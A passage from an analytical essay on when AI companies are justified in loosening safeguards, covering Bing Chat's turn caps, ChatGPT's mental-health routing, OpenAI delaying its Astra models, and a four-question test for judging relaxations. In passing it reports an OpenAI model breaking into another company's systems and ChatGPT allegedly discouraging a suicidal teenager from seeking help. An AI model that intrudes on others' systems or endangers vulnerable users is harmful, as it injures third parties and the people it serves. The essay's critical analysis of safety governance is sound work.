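Five days later, according to OnMSFT (2023), Mehdi announced the increase to 15 turns, which Microsoft had identified less than a month before as the length at which problems occurred. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported a limit of 20 turns by the end of March, and Okemwa (2023), in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, reported the last increase in the table.

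Microsoft did have a way to check whether longer conversations had become safe. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), last updated that April, describes it. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, and another chatbot played the user. GPT-4 then labelled the resulting conversations, using guidelines that the experts had refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones. Microsoft used the labels to score how well Bing avoided harmful content. It updated its measurements of harmful content and product performance whenever it changed the product or a safeguard.

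Microsoft probably had safety scores for five, ten and 20 turns, but the document contains none of them. It still describes the cap on turns as a protection against what it calls conversational drift, and adds that Microsoft was looking for other solutions. By then the company had also added a choice of tones and a turn counter. The counter warned users when a conversation was about to end, which made the cap less annoying without weakening it.

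Loosening the cap was partly excusable because the stakes were low. Rude replies from a search engine could embarrass Microsoft, and a disturbed user could come to harm, but the company could restore the old cap within hours. Loosening a safeguard in small steps and watching the results is sensible when failures show up quickly and do little damage, but it would be a poor method for a filter against biological weapons, because the first visible failure could be a catastrophe.

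### ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions, 2025

In its May 2025 account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking help and had given him harmful information. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

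A week after the suit, OpenAI announced that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different model. Its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. This is similar to a fallback, except that the second model was more careful instead of less capable. Its answers might still be slower and less warm.

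After the routing began in September, many paying adults complained that ChatGPT had moved them away from GPT-4o, the model they had picked, over emotional but harmless messages and without clear notice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. Only users who already suspected a switch would know to ask.

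On October 14, 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He said the company could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. He also announced a version with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o, due within weeks, and erotica for verified adults, due in December. After a day of criticism, Altman added that OpenAI was not loosening any policies related to mental health, which is hard to reconcile with the first post unless "policies" means something narrower than "restrictions".

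Altman's post contained no evidence. OpenAI published some on October 27, from tests comparing the previous version of GPT-5 with an update introduced on October 3. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts, and it ran the tests on conversations chosen to be difficult. The table gives the share of each version's answers that met OpenAI's standards.

| Subject of the conversation | August version | October version |
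|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

These large improvements support Altman's claim that something had changed besides the limit. But they come from OpenAI's own tests, in which the clinicians who judged answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The failure rate in ordinary use should be well below the 9% on the hard test cases, but even a low rate would affect many of those 1.2 million people.

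Altman justified the relaxation by the loss to users without mental-health problems, but OpenAI published no comparable figures on performance. It did not report how many harmless conversations the routing had caught, or how many it would catch after the change. Anthropic did the reverse when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter, publishing the drop in fallbacks but not the miss rate. In both cases, outsiders can see the effect on either safety or performance, but not both.

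In November, the New York Times reported that Turley had declared a "Code Orange" in October and told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. According to the newspaper, he wrote that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo listed goals that included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The people deciding whether ChatGPT was safe enough to loosen its restrictions worked at a company that had just set a user growth target, which loosening them would help it meet. That is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence than they provided. It does not prove that OpenAI loosened the restrictions to reach the target, and a restriction that annoys healthy adults for no benefit is worth removing whatever the motive.

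OpenAI did part of what Altman had announced. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, had a warmer default tone and more personality options. By then OpenAI had also promised to test every new model for emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies. In January 2026, it began to estimate users' ages from their behaviour so that it could apply stricter rules to teenagers. In February, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for everyone, which ended the dispute over moving users away from that model. OpenAI postponed the erotica planned for December to early 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

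By August 2026, OpenAI was also introducing ChatGPT for Teens, which eWeek describes as having stronger safeguards for users aged 13 to 17 and optional parental controls. The company had therefore moved from one cautious setting for everyone toward different limits for adults and minors. This reduces the loss for adults if the company can tell the two groups apart. An adult mistaken for a teenager gets the stricter version until they prove their age.

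### What pushes the other way

The Raine family sued OpenAI before it introduced its strictest measures, and seven more suits followed in California on a single day in November 2025. Lawsuits give a company a strong incentive to act when a family has the conversation logs and can connect them to a death. The incentive is much weaker when the harm is spread thinly across many people, as when users slowly come to depend on a chatbot, or when nobody can trace an attack back to a model. Lawsuits can also make a company too cautious, because a person who wanted a sympathetic answer and got a crisis line's number has also lost something but is unlikely to sue.

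Regulators added pressure in the same months. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. On October 13, the day before Altman's post, California's governor signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. That amount is trivial for a single claim, but the total could be serious if the same fault affected many thousands of users.

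In the Bing case, reputational pressure led Microsoft to impose limits about ten days after launch, without a lawsuit or order. But bad publicity fades, and a strange answer reported in a newspaper causes it more reliably than a slightly higher risk of something terrible does.

Companies have also held back models. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Several weeks later, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results on alignment tests.

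These expensive delays are better evidence of restraint than any promise. They also show how much depends on how OpenAI interprets its framework. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI should halt development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August it had not yet decided that Astra was such a model, and it let work on Astra continue where the new security requirements were met. This probably complied with the framework, but a reader who took "halt" literally might have expected OpenAI to stop more of the work. Customers were using GPT-6 Astra by late September.

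OpenAI tightened its rules after one of its models had broken into another company's systems. An incident like that makes the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent visible for a while, which removes the strongest pressure to loosen them. That pressure may return as the memory fades, because the 20% overhead will still appear in every month's accounts.

### How to tell a justified relaxation from an erosion of standards

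Companies should loosen some safeguards. Emergency measures are often too strict because the people who design them have little time and don't know how large the danger is. But a company giving in to pressure can make the same announcement as one correcting a mistake. Four questions help to tell the two apart.

When a company imposes a restriction, it can say what result would justify loosening it. Even an imperfect rule lets outsiders see whether the company waited for that result or loosened the restriction after users complained.

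After loosening a safeguard, the company has to test the loosened version in the conditions where the original problem appeared. Results for a stricter or earlier version are not enough. For rare harms, the test has to include deliberate attacks or simulated cases, because a lack of incidents after release is weak evidence of safety.

**Did a better method reduce the loss, or did only the limit move?** The company can answer this by testing its old safeguard at the new limit. Here is an invented example:

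| Safeguard | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old method, old limit | 5% | 2% |
| Old method, new limit | 1% | 10% |
| New method, new limit | 1% | 3% |

The middle row shows what loosening the threshold alone would have done. The new method avoids most of that damage, which is real progress, but it misses 3% of dangerous requests, up from 2%. Someone still has to argue that far fewer false positives are worth the extra misses, and saying that the classifier improved doesn't justify that tradeoff. Developers justified the narrowed STIBP patch fairly well, because they published the speed gain and said which programs would lose protection.

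**Who approved the change, and was it disclosed?** Someone who must put their name to a relaxed limit has a reason to ask for the evidence first. Disclosure should cover the old limit, the new one and the remaining risk. A company may need to keep some details from attackers, but it can share them with a regulator or an outside evaluator.

The answers for Microsoft and OpenAI are mixed:

| Question | Bing limits | ChatGPT restrictions |
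|---|---|---|
| Rule written beforehand? | No published rule, only an intention to raise the caps | No published rule |
| Safety measured again? | Probably, but Microsoft published no results | Yes, with results published 13 days after the announcement |
| Better method? | Possibly; Microsoft cited progress without giving details | Yes, a retrained model and later age estimates |
| Who signed? | Executives announced the changes; the approver is unknown | Altman announced it; the approver is unknown |
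| Disclosed? | The new caps, usually, but not the risk | The plan and the safety scores, but not the false positives or the usage target |

I think the Bing relaxation was justified but badly documented. The harm was mild and easy to reverse, the steps were small, and Microsoft had a working method for catching problems. Its approach in March 2023 would be unacceptable for a safeguard against more serious harm, because the public could rely only on an executive's confidence.

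The ChatGPT relaxation is a harder case. OpenAI had better evidence than Microsoft and a real improvement to point to, so it was not just giving in to user complaints. But the October scores came from the version OpenAI had made safer, while users were waiting for a warmer personality. Warmth would probably increase emotional reliance, so those scores couldn't establish that the warmer version, which didn't exist yet, would be safe. Altman could have said that OpenAI would relax the restrictions if the new version kept its scores. Instead, he announced that relaxing them would be safe and promised erotica by a date that the company then missed.

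When OpenAI introduced the routing in September, it could have avoided much of the doubt by committing to end it for adults once a new model met the company's standards in, say, 90% of difficult conversations on each subject, and to publish how many harmless conversations it had rerouted in the meantime. By OpenAI's later figures, the October version would have met the 90% threshold.
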